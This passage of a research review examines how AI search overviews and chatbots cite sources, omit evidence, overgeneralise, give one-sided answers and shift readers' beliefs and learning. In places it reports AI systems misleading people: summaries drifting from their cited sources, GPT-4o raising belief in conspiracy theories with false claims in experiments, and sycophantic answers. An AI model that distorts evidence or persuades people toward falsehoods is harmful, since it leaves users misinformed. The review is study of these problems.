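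That amounts to roughly 110 pages on which Google gave an expectant or new parent two conflicting answers. The comparison doesn't show which answer was wrong, and an overview could conflict with a snippet while matching its own sources. While 97% of the overviews addressed the question, only 11% included medical safeguards. Hu and colleagues also rated the most frequently cited websites, and those of low or medium credibility accounted for nearly half of the citations.

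### Why the error rates differ so much

Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in Google's health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues later studied the same product and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements. It is very unlikely that the overviews deteriorated that much between April and September. Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their questions and counted failures, as do most of the differences among the other studies' results.

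| Study | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Varied queries to four early answer engines | A sentence that its citations don't fully support | 48.5% of sentences |
| EBU and BBC | News questions to four chatbots | A significant issue of any kind | 45% of answers |
| Hu and colleagues | Pregnancy and baby care searches | A conflict between overview and snippet | 33% of pages with both |
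| Oumi, in Webb | Hard factual questions | A claim that the linked passages don't support | 33% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | A claim that the cited pages, taken together, don't support | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | A cited statement that its own cited pages don't support | About 43% of cited statements |

The failure rate of the invented answer about rice depends on how an audit counts. Three of its eight claims lack support, a failure rate of 37.5%. An audit that excludes claims without citations, as Agnoli and colleagues did, would find two failures in seven, or 29%. (They reported uncited factual claims separately, at 20.8% of all statements.) An audit that compares every claim with all the cited pages might find that a page cited for claim 2 also supports claim 6, which would lower the rate again. An audit that requires every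 claim to be supported would fail the whole answer.

For the same reason, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim depends on answer length. Oumi's overviews contained about three claims each, and those of Xu and colleagues about thirteen. Oumi found unsupported claims at three times the rate that Xu and colleagues did, but the share of overviews with at least one was similar, at between 52% and 61% for Oumi and 58% for Xu and colleagues. In a single set of overviews, one claim in nine can be unsupported while more than half of the overviews contain at least one such claim.

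The result also depends on who or what checks the statements. Agnoli and colleagues had people and HallOumi, a claim-checking model made by Oumi, assess the same 100 statements. People judged 67% of them to be supported, while the model labelled 54% as supported. The estimate of 56.7% for the full set already corrects for the model's stricter ratings, but it is uncertain, with a range of 45% to 69%.

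Agnoli and colleagues also point out that their questions were much harder than trending searches. The questions averaged 44 words, and many described a patient's situation in detail. This difficulty probably explains part of the gap between their result and that of Xu and colleagues, but perhaps not a large part, since support in the Agnoli sample fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The health figure from Xu and colleagues is also less reliable than their overall result, because it comes from 74 overviews.

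Comparisons within a single study are safer because the questions and the judge stay the same. Of these studies, only Oumi's repeated test tracks AI Overviews from one model to the next in this way, and Oumi could match only 158 questions.

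## What a summary leaves out and how it presents disagreement

A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true and supported by a source. For example, an estate agent could accurately describe a flat as bright, central and newly painted without mentioning the nightclub downstairs. Checking whether sources support each individual statement can't detect this kind of omission.

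A summary can mislead in four main ways. It can leave out material that would have changed the reader's conclusion (selective omission). It can keep the facts but alter their tone or emphasis, as when "nine in ten patients survive" becomes "one in ten patients dies" (changed framing). It can state a finding about some cases as though it held for all (overgeneralisation). It can also misstate how settled a question is, by presenting an open question as closed (false settlement) or a settled one as open (false balance).

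### Ten studies, three summaries

Suppose ten trials have tested a herbal tablet for migraine. Seven had 40 people each, and in each of these the people who took the tablet had two fewer migraine days a month than those who took a placebo. The other three had 1,000 people each and found no difference.

A system that counts studies might write, "Seven out of ten trials found that the tablet reduces migraine." The sentence is true and its citations are correct. A reader would conclude that the tablet probably works, and might buy it.

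A system that weights the trials by size would give little weight to the small ones, which had only 280 of the 3,280 participants. The average benefit is then (280 × 2 + 3,000 × 0) / 3,280, or about 0.17 days a month, and the system might write, "Across ten trials, the tablet prevented about one migraine day every six months." A reader would conclude that the tablet isn't worth buying, which is probably right. But they wouldn't know that the trials' results differ, or that none of the trials found an effect of that size. The figure also depends on the method, since some standard ways of pooling trials give small ones more weight when results differ this much.

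A system that reports the conflict might write: "Seven small trials found about two fewer migraine days a month, but three much larger ones found no benefit. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the tablet probably does little or nothing." Someone who read this would also decide against the tablet, but would understand why other people recommend it. A summary that said only "Studies disagree about whether the tablet works" would be true, but it would suggest that the evidence is evenly split.

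Language models have had trouble with this kind of problem. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit whose experts assess medical evidence. They gave the models the studies behind each of the reviewers' conclusions. The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with Cochrane on 62% of the questions. It agreed 92% of the time where every study, taken alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, but only 41% of the time where none did. The models did worst where the right answer was "uncertain", and instructions to grade the quality of each study didn't make them sceptical of weak ones. Current models are much stronger. The test was also somewhat unfair, because the models had only the abstract for about two-thirds of the studies.

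Models can also treat repetition as evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting tables of facts, such as one table from a civil registry and two copies of a different table from a single social media user. Repeating the less credible source made models more likely to choose its facts, and telling Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition only partly corrected this. On the web, a single small trial can lead to a press release and dozens of news stories, so counting pages is even less reliable than counting trials.

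### Material that never reaches the answer

A deep research agent can leave out a study by never opening it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave simple research agents 200 medical questions, each with a fixed set of studies (16 on average), and let them search for four rounds. The researchers scored every study from −1 to 1 by which way its findings pointed. They changed only the order of the search results, putting either the supporting or the opposing studies first. This moved the average score of the studies the agents read by 0.24.

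An agent that read only four of the migraine trials could open four small ones and report a benefit of two days a month. If the large trials ranked first, it would open all three and one small one, and report almost no benefit. Either report could describe its sources faithfully. The agents in the experiment ran on small models and the orderings were extreme, so the effect may be weaker in commercial products. Xiao and colleagues also devised a correction that estimates what the full set of studies would have shown. The correction reduced the effect of the ordering by 39%, but it requires a log of how likely the agent was to choose each document, which ordinary users don't have.

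Selection also affects whose experience gets into an answer. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, Reddit's own synthesis system, three times each. Within a discussion, the system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It also favoured formal, directive comments over personal accounts, and its rewriting then removed much of the remaining first-person language. A comment such as "this worked for me" can end up as general advice, which both changes its framing and overgeneralises it. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in web search. AI summaries cited social media pages and negatively framed pages but under-represented their content.

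### Changes of tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of a text. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed for 21.86% of the summaries.

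Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and in the interviews it was from negative to neutral. Complete reversals, from positive to negative or the other way, occurred in at most 4% of any model's summaries. Texts near the border of neutral are the hardest to label, so some of the changes may be labelling errors. Because the models were small or already old, the overall rate is a poor guide to current products. Alessa and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that a change of tone would influence readers.

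They also found that about 6% of the summaries matched the beginning of the original distinctly better than the middle. If a review opens with praise and mentions a faulty battery halfway through, such a summary could leave out the fault.

### From some patients to all patients

A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that, at either of two once-weekly doses, it controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, a much broader claim that isn't limited to the doses or the period tested.

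Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of papers in leading journals, and found many that made broader claims than the papers did. They checked whether a summary turned a statement about a particular group into one about a whole category, the past tense into the present, or a description of results into a recommendation. Broad claims of these kinds appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts.

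Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them worse. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. It is unclear why the instruction backfired.

The test is strict enough to count a summary as too broad if it changes "coffee did not cause" to "coffee does not cause", which many editors would accept. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, so their counts measure departures from the original, not false statements. Still, more recent evidence suggests that the tendency persists. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated sweeping scientific statements higher than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not.

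### One-sided answers to contested questions

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how nine configurations of AI search and deep research products handled 168 debate questions in August 2025. The questions came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and the wording of each favoured one side, for example "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model split each answer into statements and classed each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed.

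| Deep research agent | One-sided answers | One-sided and in the most confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 0.0% |

An answer needed only one opposing sentence to avoid being counted as one-sided. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements across all the questions in the study, yet more than half of its reports on debate questions left out one side entirely. Cautious wording does not indicate balance, since almost all of Copilot's answers were one-sided but none used the most confident tone.

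The answers also tended to follow the slant of the question. When asked why we should ban bottled water, GPT-5 mostly gave reasons for a ban. When asked why we should not, it wrote that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that plastic waste had risen at a university that banned it. A user who asked only one of these questions would see little of the other side's evidence.

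People often phrase a search in terms of what they already suspect, and they may not realise that this determines which half of the evidence they get. Someone who asks why we should ban bottled water has admittedly asked for the case in favour, and neutral wording would probably have produced more balanced answers.

In another respect the test was lenient, because it ignored where in an answer the opposing statements appeared. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found AI Overviews and Gemini taking a stance on questions such as whether to restrict meat consumption or reform immigration laws, even where both sides appeared further down the answer. Google collapses long overviews, so some readers may see only the stance.

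No later study seems to have repeated DeepTRACE on the deep research agents of late 2026, but *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on newer models. It tested GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 contested questions, supplying web pages that disagreed about the answers, and compared every claim in the models' answers with each page separately. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by at least one other. An ordinary check of claim support would pass all of these, because it needs only one supporting page. Instructing the models to give a balanced answer changed the share by less than two percentage points. The contradicting pages were usually in the minority, so the models may have sided with the majority, as counting trials does. These are small models, and the flagship versions may do better.

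A summary can also make an open question look settled by dropping words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Huang and colleagues compared answers to 11,000 search queries and found that tentative words made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. They conclude that search reduces hedging but preserves confident language. Their data only partly support this, because words that express certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% with web search and 0.5% in AI Overviews. Many of the queries were also simple factual questions, which need less hedging when the answer is based on a good source.

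### False claims as one side of a debate

More balance isn't always better. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes an Australian study of two conspiracy theories. One is that the trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails", part of a secret programme to modify the weather or climate. The other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot by a global elite to monitor and control residents. For a week in January 2026, the researchers ran neutral searches and searches that used believers' language.

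The overviews generally rejected the conspiracy theories, though often with little more than the label "misinformation". They did worse on the newer theory, about 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of them presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The wording of the search mattered here too, since "15 minute city segregation" produced a notably different summary from "15-minute cities".

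Deciding what counts as false balance takes judgement. In one of the study's examples, an overview said that critics of 15-minute cities focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Some worries about surveillance in cities are reasonable, so a different researcher might have judged that answer acceptable. Ordinary search results weren't a safe alternative, because searches phrased in believers' language also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Google replied that overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". That explains why the answers follow the user's wording, but it is a weak defence because the system also writes the conclusion.

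### Comparisons with human writers

Every summary leaves something out, and people distort too. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier findings that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise, and 54% of the 200 abstracts in their own sample already contained a broad claim. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists findings suggesting that models may now summarise better than people: human judges and language models acting as judges both tend to prefer model-written summaries, and these summaries contain fewer hallucinations than human ones. But preference is a poor test of omission, because a judge who doesn't know the source well may not notice what is missing.

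Peters and Chin-Yee made a more direct comparison, using 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain broad claims. The odds of a summary containing such claims were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. This comparison, like the one with Cochrane's reviewers, sets a high standard. The study didn't include press releases or newspaper headlines, which most patients would otherwise read and whose writers have more reason to exaggerate. DeepTRACE and the study of tone had no human comparison, so they can't show whether journalists would have done better on the same tasks.

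The right standard of fairness also depends on the question. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) judge summaries of product reviews and political tweets by whether each opinion's share of the summary matches its share of the originals. When models received a plain request, more than half of their summaries failed by one of the paper's measures. Matching shares suits a question about what buyers think, but if the question were whether the migraine tablet works, it would give most of the space to the seven small trials.

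Omissions have to be judged by whether the missing material matters. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a test for sources with a stake in the subject, such as a product review by someone the seller pays. An omission counts if the source has a stake, the answer adopts the source's claim, the stake affects how a reader should interpret that claim, and the answer doesn't disclose the stake. They have tried the test only on artificial records, so it's unclear how reliably people or software could apply it to real answers.

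The same reasoning applies to other omissions. A good summary should leave its reader with roughly the same conclusion and confidence as someone who had read all the sources carefully. For a fair comparison, a human writer should have the same sources, space and audience. Lack of space is a weaker excuse than it seems, because the summary that reported the conflict over the migraine tablet was only one sentence longer than the one that didn't.

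## How a synthesised answer changes what people believe

A summary that omits half the evidence misleads its readers only if it changes what they believe. Researchers have suggested four reasons why a synthesised answer might influence readers more than the same material spread across several pages. Each implies a testable prediction.

### Four mechanisms and a simpler explanation

People tend to give too much weight to the first thing they read on a subject, which psychologists call anchoring. If anchoring explains the influence of AI Overviews, the same summary should change beliefs much less when it appears further down the page.

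Readers may also mistake fluency for reliability, since people who talk easily about a subject often know it well. If so, polished writing is likely to persuade them even when it contains little evidence.

Citations could also raise readers' trust in an answer. A row of links suggests that somebody has checked the claims, and few readers open the links to see whether that is true. If so, broken links should raise trust about as much as working ones.

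Finally, someone who reads a single account may not realise that others exist. If so, a one-sided answer should lose most of its influence once opposing material appears beside it.

A simpler explanation is that people respond to the evidence in the answers. If so, taking out the evidence should remove most of the effect, while position and polish should hardly matter.

### One summary among twelve results

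Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the first and last of the four mechanisms in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. The team, which is not the one that audited Google's overviews, registered its hypotheses in advance and recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025. Each person saw a mock results page on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

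Every page listed twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results, and the rest also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written the summary from the same results, with instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. The benefits summary for raw milk mentioned protection against childhood asthma and left out the bacteria that can cause kidney failure, although the page had results about both. Since the summaries added no information, any effect had to come from selection, emphasis or repetition.

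| Average score on a six-point scale | Benefits summary | No summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 3.81 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Intention to consume or use it | 3.59 | 3.45 | 3.10 |
| Policy views | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.84 |

(The policy question asked about support for restrictions, but the scores make sense only if a lower number means more support.)

Each summary moved attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. With a shift of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the benefits summary would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person who saw no summary about 57% of the time. People who saw opposite summaries of the same twelve results ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

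The effects on intentions and policy views were weaker, and reliable only for the summaries of harms. But the difference between these and the favourable summaries was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

Placing the summary at the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. Judging by the average scores, a benefits summary in the middle of the page still had about two-thirds of the effect of one at the top, and a harms summary about half. Anchoring can therefore explain only part of the shift. There was even less support for the prediction about rival views, because attitudes still moved although every page had four results that pointed the other way. Those results may have weakened the effect, which can't be ruled out because nobody saw a summary on its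 own.

Summaries of benefits had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic, and of people who trusted AI. Summaries of harms changed attitudes about equally regardless of familiarity or trust, but they had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI. Participants reported their familiarity and trust only after seeing the page, so the summary could have influenced those answers. About one participant in five was wrong about whether the page had included an AI summary, but excluding these participants left the results much the same.

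The experiment had no human-written summary for comparison, so its results may apply to any short paragraph that repeats one side's points. It used invented pages whose links didn't work, and it measured attitudes immediately after people read them. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided, so a typical overview might have less effect.

The study also didn't test whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria, so readers persuaded by the harms summary were probably better informed afterwards, and those persuaded by the benefits summary were probably worse informed.

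### Links, labels and highlighted doubts

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some people saw the text labelled as AI-generated, and others saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

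The AI label lowered trust on average, although this result failed one of the study's statistical checks. Adding references to an AI answer raised trust, and invalid or invented references raised it as much as valid ones, even though people could have clicked the links to check. The increase in trust is what the citation mechanism predicts, but it was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions. The result is worrying because citations are only weakly related to the quality of Google's health answers.

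Li and Aral also tried colour-coding passages by the model's confidence in them. Highlighting low-confidence passages in orange reduced trust. Adding green highlights to high-confidence passages made the loss smaller but didn't remove it. A company that marks uncertainty honestly may therefore make its product seem less trustworthy than a competitor's that hides it. Percentages presented as other users' ratings also affected trust, even though Li and Aral had generated them at random. Google's explanation of how its overviews work had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

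People who trusted the AI answers more also spent less time on them, but this correlation doesn't show that trust made them less careful. The experiment also didn't measure beliefs about gun control or inflation, so it can't show how much a list of references changes people's minds. Misplaced trust in prominent answers predates generative AI. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which featured snippets in search results led people to overestimate how trustworthy the information was.

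### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

AI answers can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, responding to each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the estimate was still about 20%.

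In November 2026, the same three researchers reported two further experiments, with 2,193 US adults, in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). After participants discussed a theory with the AI, their average belief in it fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, which used GPT-4, and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second, which used GPT-5.2. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. These are large effects for a short conversation, but the average participant still leaned towards the theory afterwards. Of those who began above the midpoint in the second experiment, 23% ended below it.

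Most of the other replications come from overlapping teams. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to beliefs with deep religious and ethnic roots. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied it to theories about events still in progress. A separate European team also found that chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs, in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), so the result is less likely to depend on one group's methods.

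### Evidence or eloquence

*Just the Facts* also tested why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of its replies removed about a third of the factual claims, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. The effect also held when the AI aimed to inform rather than persuade, and when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of these features may have a modest effect.

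This is strong evidence against fluency as the main cause, because the version without evidence was fluent too. Fluency could still contribute, since no group received the same evidence in clumsy prose. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) came closer to that comparison by asking 69 readers with machine learning expertise to rate research abstracts in three versions: the human original, one edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Readers couldn't reliably tell the versions apart, but they rated the edited ones highest, including for trustworthiness, and the wholly AI-written ones lowest. Polishing seems to make good content more credible, but a language model's fluency isn't enough on its own to make readers trust a text. The model was small, though, and the study measured ratings of abstracts rather than changes in belief.

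Deference to AI doesn't explain the effect on conspiracy beliefs either. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI changed their minds more, but the conversations still reduced belief by about 10.7 points among people with low trust. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot and colleagues go further and conclude that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI. Distrust can still reduce the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

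Most of the effect in these results doesn't depend on conversation, which matters for search because an AI Overview is a single text. In *Just the Facts*, one message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. On British political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41% more persuasive than a fixed message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. But an overview usually doesn't respond to its reader's own reasons, whereas the message about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* did.

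### The same technique in reverse

If people respond to evidence, they may also respond to false claims that look like evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans across four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. An automated fact-check rated 22.8% of its substantive claims in favour of the theories as false. Participants still rated its arguments as stronger, and its information as newer to them, when it argued for the theories than when it argued against them.

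Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points but left the reduction almost unchanged, at 11.0 points. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Truth can therefore have an advantage, but this depends on what the model will write as well as on readers' ability to spot falsehoods.

The remaining 4.6 points are relevant to ordinary summaries. The fact-check had rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Under the accuracy instruction, only 5.9% of the claims in favour of the theories were false, yet belief in them still rose. A selection of mostly true claims can therefore lead people towards a false conclusion, as the simple count of migraine trials could.

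Opposing views also changed beliefs more in conversation than on the mock results pages. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell to about three points below its starting level. Participants had also learned that the AI had misled them, which probably contributed to the drop. Still, a direct rebuttal seems much more effective than a list of contrary headlines that readers may skip.

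### Chatbots compared with web search

Unlike these experiments, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared AI with the way people would otherwise look up political information. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and the others used a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research.

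Both groups became slightly better informed. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among searchers, while agreement with false ones fell by 0.18 and 0.10. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than searchers. Using a model that also accounts for the subjects people didn't research, the researchers found no reliable difference in learning between the two methods. This doesn't show that the methods are equivalent, because the estimates are compatible with chatbots improving knowledge by anywhere from about a third less than search to half more.

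In further trials with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to participants' knowledge. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the sycophantic version supported whatever the user already believed. Some people may therefore have moved towards the truth and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found similar results in two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. This doesn't show whether they understood the subject as deeply. Luettgau and colleagues note that their chatbots mostly lacked web search and that ordinary search engines now include AI summaries, so their study compares two methods that have since partly merged.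 It also covered one country and a few short sessions.

### How far beliefs move

The experiments used different scales, but expressing each average shift as a percentage of the scale's full range makes them roughly comparable.

| What people read | Source | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sided summary with balanced search results | Xu, Dash and colleagues | About 8% |
| A fixed message arguing for a political position | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | About 7% |
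| A conversation arguing for a political position | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | About 10% |
| A tailored message against a conspiracy theory | *Just the Facts* | About 10% |
| A conversation against a conspiracy theory | *Just the Facts* | About 13% |

On average, people move towards the position that the answer supports by about a tenth of the scale. The conspiracy studies used an AI to change people's minds with tailored arguments, so their results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary overview. Those studies are also the only ones here with evidence that the change lasts for months.

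Whether such a shift makes people better informed depends on the answer. The political knowledge trials suggest that ordinary chatbot answers inform people about as well as searching does, at least on well-documented subjects. No comparable experiment covered here tests whether people form more accurate beliefs from a typical AI Overview than from the links beneath it.

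## Learning and understanding when the search is done for you

A person can form a true belief from an AI answer without understanding the subject. Understanding usually means both knowing why something is true and being able to work out new cases. Someone might correctly believe that cooked rice shouldn't stand on the counter overnight, but not know why. The reason is that some bacteria survive boiling as spores, multiply as the rice cools, and can produce a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy. Someone who can also apply this explanation will realise that frying the rice the next day won't make it safe, and that pasta probably needs the same care.

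An accurate synthesis could leave its reader with a true belief but no understanding of why it is true. It may omit the reason, as short answers often do, and even if it includes the reason, the reader hasn't had to look for it. Someone who finds different storage times for cooked rice on two official pages has to work out why they differ, and may discover that the answer depends on how quickly the rice cooled. Someone who reads a synthesis that has already reconciled the pages doesn't have to do this. But the synthesis might also explain the role of bacteria better than either page did, so only experiments can show whether readers end up understanding less.

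*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* describes one way that shortening a text can reduce the reader's understanding. It expresses the value of a synthesis of length L as V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L), where R is how much of the source material a reader could reconstruct, U is whether the reader can safely act on the text, and C is the attention that reading takes. The formula illustrates an argument and isn't based on measurements. Cutting a long text at first raises its value, because C falls faster than R. Below some length, however, the text loses the conditions under which its claims hold, and U falls sharply. For example, "four days if you cooled it within an hour" becomes "four days", a different claim that omits the condition a reader would need to handle a new case.

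### Advice about gardens and scams

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. The researchers randomly assigned people to learn about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden or coping with a financial scam, from either a language model or ordinary web links. In most of the experiments, people could search or ask follow-up questions for as long as they liked. Participants then wrote advice for a friend.

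People who learned about a subject from AI summaries spent less time learning than people who used web search, and said they had learned fewer new things. When they then wrote advice on the subject, they put less thought into it and felt less ownership of it, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer factual references and was more like other participants' advice. Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, reports that 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the subject. These raters found the AI users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

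To test whether the difference arose because the web links contained more varied information, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people identical facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still came away with shallower knowledge. The same was true in another experiment, where everyone used Google but some saw its ordinary results and others its AI Overview.

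*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes an experiment with a chatbot that showed live web links beside its answers. Despite the links, participants who had the summary showed little interest in the original pages, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used standard Google. Melumad's explanation is that searching involves "friction", the work of finding, interpreting and combining sources oneself, and that this work helps people learn.

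These experiments are stronger evidence that people made less effort than that they understood less. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* explains that the researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and software analysis of the advice. Someone who has just read a short summary may write short advice even if they could answer questions about gardening well. The human ratings partly address this objection, because the missing detail mattered to people who might use the advice, but the raters couldn't tell whether that detail would produce more vegetables. Participants were also paid the same however well they wrote. With samples this large, even a small loss would show up consistently.

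### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, looked for a similar loss and didn't find one. In their study, 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini. Before and after the research, participants listed arguments on both sides and explained their own view. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and searchers 2.58. On a reasoning scale from 0 to 4, chatbot users' explanations scored 2.82 and searchers' scored 2.85.

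Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study could have missed a modest loss. Its results are compatible with chatbot users adding anywhere from about 0.4 fewer arguments than searchers to 0.8 more. Most people also already knew something about the topics, which left less to learn.

Differences in how long participants spent may help explain why the two sets of results differ. Melumad and Yun's AI users spent less time learning than their searchers did, but Yu and colleagues' chatbot users spent longer on the task than their searchers, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. If understanding comes from effort, a chatbot may do little harm when people spend as long with it as they would have spent searching, though it then saves them no time.

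AI explanations can also help people learn. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people understood research better from interactive AI-written summaries than from fixed summaries by human writers, even though the AI versions were much shorter. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that found generally positive effects of AI on student learning, with smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy.

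The results vary widely, however. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 studies of personalised learning aids and found an average gain in knowledge of about half a standard deviation. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and calculated that a new study could plausibly find anything from a considerable loss to a very large gain. The findings also may not apply to the many people who ask a chatbot a question only to get the answer, because students using a learning aid are trying to learn.

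### Practice with AI, then without it

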